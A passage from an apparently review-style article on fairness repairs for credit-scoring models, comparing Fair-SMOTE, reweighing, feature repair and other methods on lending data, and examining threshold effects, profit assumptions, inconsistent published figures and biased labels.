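| No repair | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
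| Optimized pre-processing | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Fairway | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

The claim about recall and F1 holds for the Taiwanese data and, by small margins, for Home Credit. On German Credit, Fair-SMOTE had the lowest recall of the four, and its F1 was no higher than either rival's. "Consistently" is also too strong for the full set of results, which covers 36 combinations of data, protected attribute and model. Fair-SMOTE had a significantly better F1 than Fairway in 20 of them, tied in 14 and did worse in two. Against optimized pre-processing, it did better in 12, tied in 20 and did worse in four.

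### Why recall fell in Germany and rose in Taiwan

About 70% of the loans in German Credit are good, and the figures fit only if good credit is the positive class. In the Taiwanese data, 22% of clients defaulted, and the low recall shows that default is the positive class, as it is in the Correlation Tuning results.

An ordinary model learns how common each outcome is. On German Credit it gives most borrowers a score above 0.5 and approves about 90% of them, so it finds nearly all the good payers. On the Taiwanese data it rates most clients as low risk and flags only 11%, so it misses most defaulters. Like FairBalance, Fair-SMOTE trains the model as if half the borrowers had defaulted, which raises everyone's estimated risk. If the lender keeps its threshold at 0.5, it approves about 54% of the German borrowers instead of 90%, and 67% of the Taiwanese clients instead of 89%.

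The lender becomes stricter on both datasets. Recall falls on German Credit because it measures the share of good payers who are approved, and it rises on the Taiwanese data because there it measures the share of defaulters who are rejected.

A baseline for the German F1 scores is approving everyone, which gives 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.82, the same as the unrepaired model. All three repairs score lower, but this is weak evidence about their value to a lender, because approving nearly everyone produces a high F1 when good payers are common.

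### Separating the fairness repair from the class balancing

Fair-SMOTE and FairBalance both equalize default rates between groups and balance the classes. In the running example, reweighing alone gives both groups the same default rate but leaves the overall rate at 28%. Balancing the classes then raises the overall rate to 50%. If the model uses the group as an input, the two steps multiply the odds of default that it learns by the following factors.

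| Change in the odds of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | × 1.56 | × 0.58 |
| Balancing repayment and default | × 2.57 | × 2.57 |
| Both, as in FairBalance | × 4 | × 1.5 |

Fair-SMOTE has the same effect if its synthetic borrowers are distributed like the real ones. Only reweighing treats the groups differently. Balancing multiplies every applicant's estimated odds of default by the same number, so it makes the lender stricter without changing how applicants rank. A lender that wanted only the fairness repair could keep the balanced data and raise the estimated risk of default above which it refuses applicants from 0.5 to 0.72. It would then make the same decisions as with reweighing alone.

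This would explain why, in the tests by Yu and colleagues on the Taiwanese data, FairBalance lowered accuracy and reweighing did not.

Class balancing that isn't meant to improve fairness changes these measures in the same way. *Generalized linear models under distribution uncertainty* (2026) compares several methods on the Taiwanese data, with default as the positive class. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how many clients a lender would refuse if it followed the predictions.

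| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 9% |
| With SMOTE | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 32% |
| With random deletion of non-defaulters | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 31% |
| With a threshold set to miss few defaulters | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 82% |

SMOTE ignores group membership, yet it raised recall and lowered precision about as much as Fair-SMOTE did. On Adult Income, Chakraborty and colleagues found that four ordinary balancing methods raised recall from 0.42 to between 0.70 and 0.74, and Fair-SMOTE raised it to 0.71. The higher recall therefore comes from balancing the outcomes. Fair-SMOTE also narrowed the gap between men and women, which the ordinary methods widened.

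The first and last rows of the table have the same F1, although a lender would refuse 9% of its clients under one policy and 82% under the other. A lender therefore cannot distinguish these policies by F1 alone.

### Did Fair-SMOTE rank borrowers better?

Youden's J is recall minus the false alarm rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it over F1 in a different field, the evaluation of AI judges. J is zero for any model that guesses at random or approves everyone, and it stays the same if the two classes are swapped. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

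| | German Credit | Taiwanese data | Home Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Optimized pre-processing | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Fairway | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

By this measure, Fair-SMOTE clearly improved the decisions on German Credit and the Taiwanese data, even though accuracy fell on both. But J still depends on the threshold. Approving one more borrower raises J only if that person's chance of repaying is above the base rate, so J is highest when the lender sets its threshold at the base rate. Balancing the classes has roughly the same effect as moving the threshold from 0.5 to the base rate, so J should rise even if the model ranks borrowers exactly as before.

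That seems to be what happened on German Credit. If the scores of good and bad payers followed two bell curves of equal width, the recall and false alarm rate would imply an AUC of 0.68 both for the unrepaired model and for Fair-SMOTE. This is only a rough calculation, but it gives no sign that Fair-SMOTE made the ranking better or worse.

Optimized pre-processing and Fair-SMOTE both have an F1 of 0.71 on German Credit, but for different reasons. If a lender refused at random one in ten of the applicants the unrepaired model approved, it would approve 85% of good payers and 73% of bad ones. Optimized pre-processing also approved 73% of bad payers, but only 75% of good ones. If these figures are right, it made the model much worse at ranking applicants, whereas Fair-SMOTE mainly made the lender stricter.

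### Some of the published figures cannot all be right

Given the base rate, recall and the false alarm rate determine precision. For Fair-SMOTE on German Credit,

precision = (0.7 × 0.62) / (0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.36) = 0.80,

but the published figure is 0.71. This matters to a lender. With a precision of 0.71, 29% of the approved borrowers would be bad risks, almost the same as the 30% in the whole data set, so the stricter selection would have achieved nothing. With 0.80, the share would fall to 20%. The published F1 of 0.71 fits the higher figure better, since a precision of 0.80 gives an F1 of 0.70 and a precision of 0.71 gives 0.66.

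On the Taiwanese data, the unrepaired model's recall and false alarm rate imply a precision of 0.50 instead of 0.70. The false alarm rate may be the wrong figure, because *Generalized linear models under distribution uncertainty* also found a precision of about 0.70 for plain logistic regression. Precision therefore fell by between 11 and 31 points after Fair-SMOTE.

The published figures for Home Credit conflict most clearly. Accuracy is an average of recall and one minus the false alarm rate, weighted by the size of each class. For the unrepaired model these are 0.31 and 0.82, so accuracy must lie between them and cannot be the published 0.86. Fair-SMOTE raised recall slightly and left the false alarm rate at 0.18, which should have raised accuracy a little, but the published accuracy falls by 11 points.

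Chakraborty and colleagues took the median of each measure separately, so the figures in a row can come from different runs. That would explain small mismatches, but gaps this large would arise only if results varied widely between runs. The Taiwanese results for Fair-SMOTE are more believable because other studies of class balancing found similar ones. The Home Credit results are too inconsistent to show whether the repair helped or hurt.

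On Home Credit, F1 at the usual threshold can also be especially misleading. In *Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026), three of four ordinary models predicted that no applicant would default, so their recall and F1 for default were zero, although all four were 87% to 92% accurate. A repair that led such a model to correctly identify even one defaulter would raise its F1.

### Recent tests of class balancing

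*SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002), the paper that introduced the resampling technique of that name, cited advice to first consider whether a new threshold could replace resampling. More recent studies have measured the effects of resampling and changing the threshold separately.

Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, derived how synthetic rows change a model's scores. Suppose a lender adds synthetic defaulters. For an applicant with features x, the log-odds of default rise by

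log(1 + (w / π) × g(x) / f(x)),

where π is the share of real borrowers who defaulted, w is the amount of synthetic defaulters added on the same scale, and f(x) and g(x) are how common such features are among real and synthetic defaulters. If the synthetic defaulters are distributed exactly like the real ones, g(x) / f(x) is always 1 and everyone's score shifts equally, which a new threshold can undo.

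In the running example, adding 440 synthetic defaulters to the 280 real ones multiplies the odds of default by 720/280 = 2.57. But the multiplier is 4.1 where synthetic defaulters are twice as common as they should be, and 1.8 where they are half as common as they should be. Two applicants with the same risk then get different scores, and no single threshold can correct that.

Hassanat and colleagues tested 91 oversampling methods on medical, accident and fraud data, among others. Across 614 combinations of method and data set, the median change in F1 was +0.06, while the median change in AUC was −0.0002. They call this the "threshold-shift illusion". They also compared the best oversampling method on each data set with the best of three simple alternatives (leaving the data alone, weighting the classes and tuning the threshold). The oversampling method's F1 was not significantly higher in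 any of the 17 comparisons.

Musayev (2026) reports more favourable results for SMOTE in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*. In 45 prediction tasks, tuning the threshold on separate validation data raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and combining SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised it by 0.076.

| Average change in F1 | Tuned threshold | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
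| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

Adding SMOTE helped only the neural network, and the other three models did better with a tuned threshold alone. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (2022) had found much the same, with balancing and threshold tuning giving similar F1 scores except for weak classifiers, one of which was also a neural network. *Measuring fairness of synthetic oversampling on credit datasets* found that oversampling also changed gender gaps more when the classifier was weak, and could create new ones.

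None of Musayev's tasks concerned lending, and 30 of the 45 used artificial data. Tuning the threshold did not help in tasks with fewer than five negatives per positive, but there were only four of these, one about breast cancer and three about classifying wines, and the default threshold may already work well for them. Tuning could still help on the Taiwanese data, which have 3.5 non-defaulters per defaulter, because the model there misses most defaulters and F1 has much more room to improve.

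These studies tested ordinary oversampling, not repairs that also treat groups differently. But they show that a higher F1 at a fixed threshold is weak evidence that the model learned anything from synthetic borrowers. Some published gains may instead come from data leakage. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that 37% of SMOTE applications resample the data before splitting them, which puts near-copies of test cases into the training set.

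### What the measures mean for lenders and applicants

The same word can describe something a lender wants or something an applicant wants, depending on the positive class.

| | Repayment is positive | Default is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of good payers who get a loan | Share of defaulters whom the lender refuses |
| Precision | Share of approved borrowers who repay | Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted |
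| False alarm rate | Share of defaulters who get a loan | Share of good payers whom the lender refuses |

F1 is harder for lenders and applicants to interpret than precision or recall. It combines the two, which are shares of different groups of people, and weights them equally regardless of how much a default or a wrongful refusal costs.

On the Taiwanese data, Fair-SMOTE raises recall from 0.25 to 0.58. If a bank refused credit to everyone the model flagged, then out of 10,000 clients it would refuse about 730 more defaulters than before, but also about 1,480 more good payers. A good payer's chance of approval would fall from 93% to 74%. Most of the extra refusals would go to good payers, though the bank may still gain, depending on what a default costs.

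Balancing also makes the scores useless as probabilities unless the lender corrects them. In the running example, a borrower with a 28% risk of default would get a score of 50%. A lender that uses scores to set interest rates would overcharge nearly everyone. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) therefore recommends recalibrating the model (adjusting its scores to match observed default rates) whenever a decision depends on the probabilities.

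To find out whether a repair has made the ranking worse, a lender can set the thresholds so that the original and repaired models approve the same number of applicants. In the running example, if both approve 670 of the 1,000 borrowers, then

- recall is the number of approved repayers divided by 720,
- precision is the same number divided by 670, and
- F1 is twice that number divided by 1,390.

When the number of approved loans is fixed, recall, precision and F1 must rise or fall together. Accuracy moves with them, as does F1 with default as the positive class, so the same model scores best on every measure. Fixing the number also matches practice at many lenders, whose funds limit the number of loans they can make. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) includes such a limit in its tests on the Taiwanese data.

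*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* points out that fairness measures based on approvals also depend on the model's threshold, so changing it can shrink or widen a gap while the scores stay the same. Two repairs can have similar accuracy and similar fairness gaps but approve very different numbers of people. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) found this on Adult Income and a credit data set, where one method equalized the groups by approving fewer men.

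A comparison at one approval rate may not hold at another. A repaired model might rank the safest applicants as well as the original did but rank those in the middle less accurately. It would then do as well as the original if the lender approves 20% of applicants, but worse if the lender approves 60%. A lender that hasn't decided how many loans to make needs a curve showing how many good payers and defaulters each model would approve at every threshold.

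## How much accuracy and profit is lost on credit data?

In tests on lending data, reweighing usually makes a model slightly worse at telling good payers from bad ones, and learned fair representations often leave it no better than guessing. Feature repair has had effects ranging from a small improvement in this ability to a near-total loss of it. The effect on profit is harder to determine, because profit also depends on what the lender earns on a good loan, what it loses on a bad one and how many loans it makes.

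### Why a small loss of accuracy can be expensive

The earlier profit calculations assumed that a lender gains 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 400 on a default. If a repaid loan instead earns 10 dollars and a default costs 50, the model in the running example earns 570 × 10 − 100 × 50 = 700 dollars. Approving everyone corrects 150 wrongful refusals, which gains 1,500 dollars, but adds 180 defaults, which cost 9,000, so the lender loses 6,800 dollars overall. Accuracy falls only from 75% to 72%, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

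A loan with a default probability p earns (1 − p) × 10 − p × 50 dollars on average, so it breaks even when p is one in six. For accuracy, however, approving an applicant is more likely to be right than wrong whenever p is below one half. Approving someone with a 25% risk of default therefore raises expected accuracy but loses 5 dollars on average. If a repair leads the lender to approve many such applicants, accuracy can rise while profit falls.

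Profit estimates have their own weakness, because they depend on assumed margins and losses. If a default cost 60 dollars instead of 50, the model in the example would lose 300 dollars instead of earning 700. The two main studies that report profit make very different assumptions. Kozodoi and colleagues assume that a repaid loan earns 26.64% of the amount lent. They assume that the lender recovers everything in 55% of defaults, nothing in 10%, and an evenly distributed share in the rest, so the average loss is 27.5%. Moldovan (2022), in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring*, assumes a return of 34% and a loss of 90%, after discussions with a Romanian bank. The table applies each set of assumptions to the running example, with loans of 100 dollars.

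| Assumptions | Break-even risk of default | Profit with the model | Profit from approving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 10, lose 50 | 17% | 700 | −6,800 |
| Earn 34, lose 90 (Moldovan) | 27% | 10,380 | −720 |
| Earn 26.64, lose 27.50 (Kozodoi and colleagues) | 49% | 12,435 | 11,481 |

Under the last set of assumptions, a lender gains little from screening applicants, so a repair that damages the model would also reduce profit only slightly. Neither study subtracts the lender's own borrowing costs. Subtracting them would make good loans less profitable and defaults relatively more important.

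### Five comparisons on lending data

Three later studies add to the evidence from Kozodoi and Moldovan. Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, tested six methods on five public data sets. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, tested eight methods alone and in pairs. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used records from a digital lender in Southern Europe.

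| | Lending data | Protected attribute | Models trained on repaired data | Main measures of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozodoi and colleagues | Seven data sets with 1,000 to 307,511 rows | Age (under 25) | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, XGBoost | AUC, profit |
| Moldovan | German Credit and 21,568 Romanian consumer loans | Age (under 25) | Logistic regression | Balanced accuracy, profit |
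| Giang Thi Thu and colleagues | Five data sets with 678 to 38,896 rows | Sex | Decision tree, naive Bayes, neural network, nearest neighbours | Accuracy, balanced accuracy |
| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues | German Credit | Age, or age and sex | Mainly logistic regression | Accuracy |
| Alcarva | 20,000 applications | Ethnic and socioeconomic group, inferred from surname and postcode | Logistic regression | AUC, Brier score |

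The protected attribute affects how much bias a repair has to remove. In the Romanian data, the reported gap and ratio imply that Moldovan's unrepaired model approved about 13% of applicants under 25 and 72% of older ones. In the data sets of Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, the average gap between men and women was only about four percentage points.

### Reweighing

Reweighing has the most consistent results. The table shows the three tests that report both a measure of prediction and the disparate impact ratio.

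| | Prediction before | Prediction after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (Moldovan) | 71.2% balanced accuracy | 70.4% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Romanian loans (Moldovan) | 77.6% balanced accuracy | 76.4% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Southern European loans (Alcarva) | AUC of 0.734 | 0.723 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

On the Romanian loans, the model's approval rate for applicants under 25 rose from about 13% to 57%, while the rate for older applicants fell from about 72% to 70%. People under 25 made up only 4% of the data, and a group that small can gain a great deal with little effect on overall accuracy.

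Kozodoi and colleagues found a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. Reweighing narrowed the gap in approval rates by 66% on average and lowered AUC by 3.2%, which would take an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.73. One likely reason is that they used the weights to resample borrowers at random instead of passing them to the learning algorithm. Random resampling adds noise, especially in small data sets.

Alcarva's loss of 1.1 AUC points is the difference between a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients before and after reweighing. A lender would lose more, 6.9 points, if it switched to the reweighed regression from Alcarva's most accurate model, an unrepaired neural network with an AUC of 0.792. The network was less fair, however, with a ratio of 0.58.

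These results may be unreliable because several of Alcarva's figures conflict. The unrepaired regression was 78.5% accurate, less than the 84.8% it would have reached by approving everyone. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.162, which is worse than the 0.129 from assigning everyone the same 15.2% risk of default. The reported gap and ratio also imply that the model approved only about 12% of the disadvantaged group and 17% of everyone else. A model that refused so many people could not have been 78.5% accurate when 85% of borrowers repaid.

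A small change in overall accuracy can also hide a larger change in who bears the errors. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated data where an outcome affected 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of everyone else. They had medical diagnoses in mind and assumed that the recorded outcomes were correct. Reweighing barely changed overall accuracy, but the model missed six percentage points more of the minority's cases, or about 82 more people per 10,000 members of the group. These additional missed cases accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent improvement in fairness. If the outcome were default, those people would be borrowers who received loans and did not repay them. If each default cost the lender 50 dollars, the combined loss would cancel the profit on 410 repaid loans.

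### Why the profit estimates disagree

According to Kozodoi and colleagues, reweighing reduced profit by 23% on average. In Moldovan's tests, profit barely changed, falling from 0.321 to 0.319 on the Romanian loans and rising from 0.157 to 0.160 on German Credit. The studies probably disagree mostly because they calculate profit differently.

Moldovan's figures seem to show profit per loan granted, not the lender's total profit. One method in the Romanian test had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% and a profit of 0.269. This is what an average loan earns if the lender approves everyone, since 94.3% of borrowers repaid:

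0.943 × 0.34 − 0.057 × 0.90 = 0.269.

The published formula, 0.34 times the true positive rate minus 0.9 times the false positive rate, would give −0.56 for the same policy. The unrepaired model's profit of 0.321 could not be profit per applicant either, because only a perfect model could earn that much.

Measuring profit per applicant instead of per loan reverses the ranking. The unrepaired model approved about 70% of applicants, so its profit was about 0.70 × 0.321 = 0.22 per applicant, while a lender that approved everyone would earn 0.27. On Moldovan's assumptions about margins and losses, the unrepaired model refused far too many people, and a lender would have earned more with a lower threshold. The model's profit per loan is high because it approved only the safest borrowers.

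By the formula Kozodoi and colleagues published, approving everyone in German Credit would earn about 10 cents per euro lent, but their chart shows the best scorecards earning only about 3.5 to 6.5 cents. Either these scorecards did worse than no screening, or the researchers calculated profit differently from their formula. The formula also counts the interest a lender misses by refusing a good payer twice, by leaving it out of the gains and then subtracting it as a loss.

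Averaging percentages adds to the uncertainty, because the same fall in profit is a larger percentage where profits are low. In the PAKDD data, from a 2010 data mining competition, profits in the chart range from roughly 0.8 to 1.6 cents per euro, so a fall of 0.4 cents from the highest is a loss of 25%. On Home Credit, where profits are close to 4 cents, the same fall would be about 10%. The average loss of 23% therefore does not mean that a typical lender would lose nearly a quarter of its profit.

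### Feature repair

The loss of accuracy and profit from feature repair varies much more between studies. Kozodoi and colleagues found that the disparate impact remover raised AUC by 0.8% but lowered profit by 10.6%. AUC can rise while profit falls because AUC covers every threshold, while profit depends on the one the lender uses. The repair narrowed the gap in approval rates by only 5%. The researchers tuned the settings of their methods, which may have favoured a weak repair that kept most of the original information.

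On the Romanian loans, by contrast, Moldovan found that feature repair raised the disparate impact ratio to 0.96 and cut balanced accuracy from 77.6% to 50.7%. The decision threshold is a more likely cause of this drop than the loss of nearly all the useful information. The repaired model approved about 97% of older applicants and 94% of younger ones, and a model that approves nearly everyone has a balanced accuracy close to 50% however well it ranks them. With a default rate of 5.7%, an ordinary model will approve nearly everyone at a threshold of 0.5.

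Two of the methods that Moldovan applied during training show the same pattern. Adversarial debiasing approved about 97% of older applicants and had a balanced accuracy of 64.5%, while exponentiated gradient reduction approved about 94% and had a balanced accuracy of 55.9%. Reweighing and the unrepaired model had much higher balanced accuracy and approved about 70%. Moldovan's comparison therefore mixes the effect of the repairs with the effect of different approval rates.

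In Moldovan's test on German Credit, feature repair reduced balanced accuracy from 71.2% to 67.4%, far less than the fall from about 72% to 50% that Feldman and colleagues had reported. Giang Thi Thu and colleagues also found modest losses on most data sets. The table shows their balanced accuracy, averaged over four ordinary models. The last column shows AdaFair, which acts during training.

| | No repair | Feature repair | Learned fair representations | AdaFair |
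|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 72.0% | 69.0% | 52.3% | 85.8% |
| Taiwanese card data | 58.2% | 56.4% | 50.3% | 64.6% |
| Central Asian loans | 92.3% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 99.3% |
| German Credit | 60.0% | 58.5% | 52.5% | 55.5% |
| PAKDD | 51.3% | 50.8% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. On Credit Approval, feature repair lowered a decision tree's balanced accuracy by 22 points but raised that of naive Bayes, a simple probability model, by six. Across all 20 combinations of data set and model, the median loss was 0.4 points, with balanced accuracy falling in 12 and rising in eight. Repair narrowed the approval gap in 12 combinations and widened it in eight. Overall, the lenders in these data sets would have lost little accuracy and gained little fairness. Each result comes from a single split of the data, so chance may explain many of the smaller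 changes.

### Learned fair representations

The studies agree most clearly about learned fair representations, which describe each applicant by similarity to a few prototypes. In all 20 tests by Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, balanced accuracy was between 45% and 58%. A neural network trained on the repaired German Credit data had equal approval, true positive and false positive rates for men and women. Its balanced accuracy was exactly 50% and its accuracy was 69.7%, which is consistent with the model approving every applicant.

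Moldovan called this method promising because it met several fairness targets. But its balanced accuracy was 57.8% on the Romanian loans and 55.3% on German Credit, where profit per loan fell from 0.157 to 0.004. These losses are consistent with the earlier result on Adult Income by Goethals and colleagues. The method might do better with careful tuning, but none of these tests gives a lender a good reason to prefer it to reweighing.

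Optimized pre-processing, which rewrites features and labels at random within set limits, also did badly. It was so slow that Moldovan had to cut the data to five features plus the protected attribute. On the Romanian loans, the disparate impact ratio then fell to zero, so almost no applicants under 25 were approved, and balanced accuracy fell to 56.6%.

### Methods applied during and after training

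*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) suggests that methods applied during training may balance fairness and accuracy better than changing the data beforehand or the decisions afterwards. Kozodoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In the table, a negative change in a gap means it narrowed. The gap in error rates is the absolute value of the average odds difference.

| | AUC | Profit | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates |
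|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | | | | |
| Reweighing | −3.2% | −23.0% | −66% | −61% |
| Feature repair | +0.8% | −10.6% | −5% | −5% |
| **During training** | | | | |
| Prejudice remover | +0.4% | −4.3% | −12% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | −0.2% | −13.9% | −9% | −3% |
| Meta fair algorithm | −3.0% | −7.3% | +7% | +21% |
| **After training** | | | | |
| Reject option classification | −8.6% | −30.7% | −75% | −75% |
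| Equalized odds processor | −16.2% | −59.7% | −26% | +11% |
| Platt scaling by group | −0.5% | −27.0% | +85% | +108% |

The prejudice remover adds a penalty for any statistical link between the predictions and the protected attribute. Kozodoi and colleagues preferred it because it kept the most profit. But they set the strength of the penalty to maximize profit, and the method narrowed the approval gap by only 12%. It lost 0.37% of profit for each percentage point by which it narrowed the gap, compared with 0.35% for reweighing and 0.41% for reject option classification. This comparison is crude, because closing the last part of a gap may cost more than closing the first. Still, it shows only that the prejudice remover made a smaller change than reweighing, not that it was more efficient.

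Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict each applicant's group from the first network's output, and trains the first to make that prediction harder. In Alcarva's study, applying it to a gradient-boosting model gave an AUC of 0.765 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.84. That AUC is higher than the reweighed regression's, but gradient boosting also started higher. Alcarva reports AUCs above 0.78 for the more complex models before repair, so debiasing lowered AUC by at least 1.5 points, slightly more than reweighing did.

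AdaFair, which trains a sequence of simple models and gives more weight to unfair errors at each step, had the best balanced accuracy on three of the five data sets used by Giang Thi Thu and colleagues. On PAKDD, its fairness scores were perfect but its balanced accuracy was 50%, because it gave everyone the same answer. On German Credit, it did worse than the ordinary models did on average. These two results conflict with the researchers' conclusion that AdaFair improved both accuracy and fairness on all five data sets. They compared it with simple models at default settings, but combining many models often improves accuracy without any attempt at fairness, so AdaBoost, the method on which AdaFair builds, would have been a better baseline.

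Among the methods applied after training, reject option classification closed the largest share of the gap. It leaves confident decisions alone, but near the threshold it approves members of the disadvantaged group and refuses members of the advantaged group. On German Credit, Moldovan found that it raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.59 to 0.94 and lowered balanced accuracy by only 0.1 points, but profit per loan fell by almost a quarter, from 0.157 to 0.119. The large fall in AUC that Kozodoi and colleagues report for this method may partly reflect how they measured it, because a method that outputs only yes or no does not rank the applicants it approves, or those it refuses, against each other.

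Another approach sets thresholds without using a protected attribute. Purdue University's *Making AI credit decisions fairer without sacrificing performance* reports that credit models performed up to 20% worse for applicants with incomplete financial histories, so the researchers set different approval thresholds according to how complete an applicant's history is. This may help creditworthy people with short records, but it will reduce a racial or gender gap only if that gap comes from incomplete histories.

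### Combining methods

A lender could reweigh its data and then adjust the model's decisions. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested such pairs of methods from different stages, and the results on German Credit were erratic. The prejudice remover was 61% accurate alone, 67% with reject option classification and 37% with Platt scaling. When age was the only protected attribute, the most accurate pair reached 70%.

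Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also reported that a lender could narrow the gap in error rates by a third while losing less than 2% in accuracy. However, about 70% of the loans are good, so approving everyone would match their best accuracy and leave no gap in error rates. The researchers chose thresholds to maximize the average of the two groups' accuracies, which they call balanced accuracy. Other studies use that term for the average of accuracy on good payers and accuracy on bad payers, which would have penalized approving everyone.

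Their simulations seem to show larger benefits. In one run, reweighing alone was 4% accurate and the prejudice remover alone was 7% accurate, but together they reached 97%. Reversing every answer of a yes-or-no model that is 4% accurate would make it 96% accurate, so the low figures suggest that the code swapped the two classes somewhere. Over 50 runs, the same pair had a median accuracy of 74%, compared with about 60% for each method alone, but swapped classes could also have lowered the separate results in those runs.

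### Mortgages

Mortgages involve larger sums and different losses, so results from credit cards and small consumer loans may not carry over. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* uses mortgage data to test a method applied during training. It measures fairness by how much refused applicants would have to change to get approval, for example by raising their income. Refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model met the usual fairness criteria.

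One version of the method cut this gap by more than half, with modest changes in prediction and little change in credit losses. Another version also accounted for how changing one feature affects others, such as how a higher income lowers the debt ratio. It cut the gap by more than 90%, but credit losses rose. The risk-adjusted return on capital fell but stayed positive in both cases. These results support the general pattern that larger reductions in a gap sacrifice more accuracy or profit, but they do not show how much would be lost by repairing the data before training.

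*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) tests data repair before training, using 83,808 mortgage applications by Black and White borrowers in Wisconsin. Its label is whether the lender granted the loan, not whether the borrower repaid. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with past lenders and cannot be used to estimate losses from default. A fall in accuracy could mean that the model avoided those lenders' bias.

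### How the price rises as the gap closes

Kozodoi and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how much profit lenders lose as lending becomes fairer. In the best combinations of profit and fairness from their tests, reducing the gap in error rates below 0.2 cost 4.9% of profit on average, compared with the most profitable scorecard. Closing the gap completely cost more than 35%. They chose these combinations by their results on the test data, so a lender should expect to do somewhat worse.

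The cheaper target is also lenient. The model in the running example already meets it, with an average odds difference of −0.115, yet approves 83% of good payers in group A and only 71% in group B. A lender could therefore achieve what Kozodoi and colleagues call a reasonable reduction in discrimination and still leave a difference that many applicants would consider unfair.

Costs tend to rise in this way because a lender that wants to approve more people from one group starts with those just below the threshold. If a repaid loan earns 10 dollars and a default costs 50, approving someone with a 20% risk of default loses 2 dollars on average. To approve more people after that, the lender has to accept applicants with a 30% risk, losing an average of 8 dollars on each, and then applicants with a 40% risk, losing an average of 14.

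## Is the loss real if the recorded outcomes are biased or missing?

Studies of data repair measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong about one group, a model that predicts its members' outcomes correctly will look less accurate than it is. The records also leave out everyone the lender refused, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a fairer model would have been right to approve those applicants.

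### A correct model that scores 88%

In the running example, 240 of group B's 400 borrowers have a "repaid" label. Suppose 288 were good risks and the records wrongly list 48 of them as defaulters. A model that judges every borrower correctly would match the records for only 352 of the 400, so its measured accuracy would be 88%. A model that copies the records and their mistakes would score 100%. A lender that compared the two on its own test data would choose the wrong one and conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points.

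The same mistakes distort measured fairness. The correct model approves all 240 recorded repayers, but it also approves 48 of the 160 recorded defaulters, for an apparent false positive rate of 30%. If it also judges group A perfectly and A's records are right, the average odds difference is 0.15, although the model makes no errors. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many fairness measures assume correct labels, and that papers that mention label bias rarely measure it. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) object that researchers blame biased labels for unfairness when they design a method, then use the same labels to measure how much accuracy the method loses.

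Biased records do not make every repair correct, however. To give both groups a repayment rate of 72%, relabelling would change 48 of B's defaults to repayments and 48 of A's repayments to defaults. But 80% of A really did repay, so even if relabelling picked exactly the right people in B, the data would still contain 48 wrong labels, all of them now in A. If it picked 48 real defaulters in B, the number of wrong labels would rise from 48 to 144.

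### When a fairness rule recovers the better model

Several theorems describe when a fairness rule leads to a more accurate model despite biased data. Most of them concern constraints during training, where the learning algorithm considers only models that meet a fairness condition. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, make these assumptions:

- Each group has a best rule for separating good risks from bad ones. It approves the same share of both groups and is wrong about the same share η of people, at random.
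- A's records are correct.
- In B, some repayers are missing from the data or have a "defaulted" label, again at random.

The algorithm then looks for the model with the fewest recorded errors among those with equal true positive rates on the biased data. Suppose B's share of the population is r, and a share ν of B's repayers have the wrong label. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds the best rule if

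(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

With r = 0.4 and η = 0.25, this holds until 83% of B's repayers have the wrong label. Beyond that point, the model with the fewest recorded errors refuses everyone in both groups.

The method works because the wrong labels fall on B's repayers at random. The best rule still approves the same share of correctly labelled repayers in both groups, so the constraint allows it. Under the constraint, a model that refuses everyone in B must also refuse everyone in A, which adds many errors when A is large.

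The table shows which methods can recover the best rule, subject to similar conditions.

| | B's repayers missing | B's repayers mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
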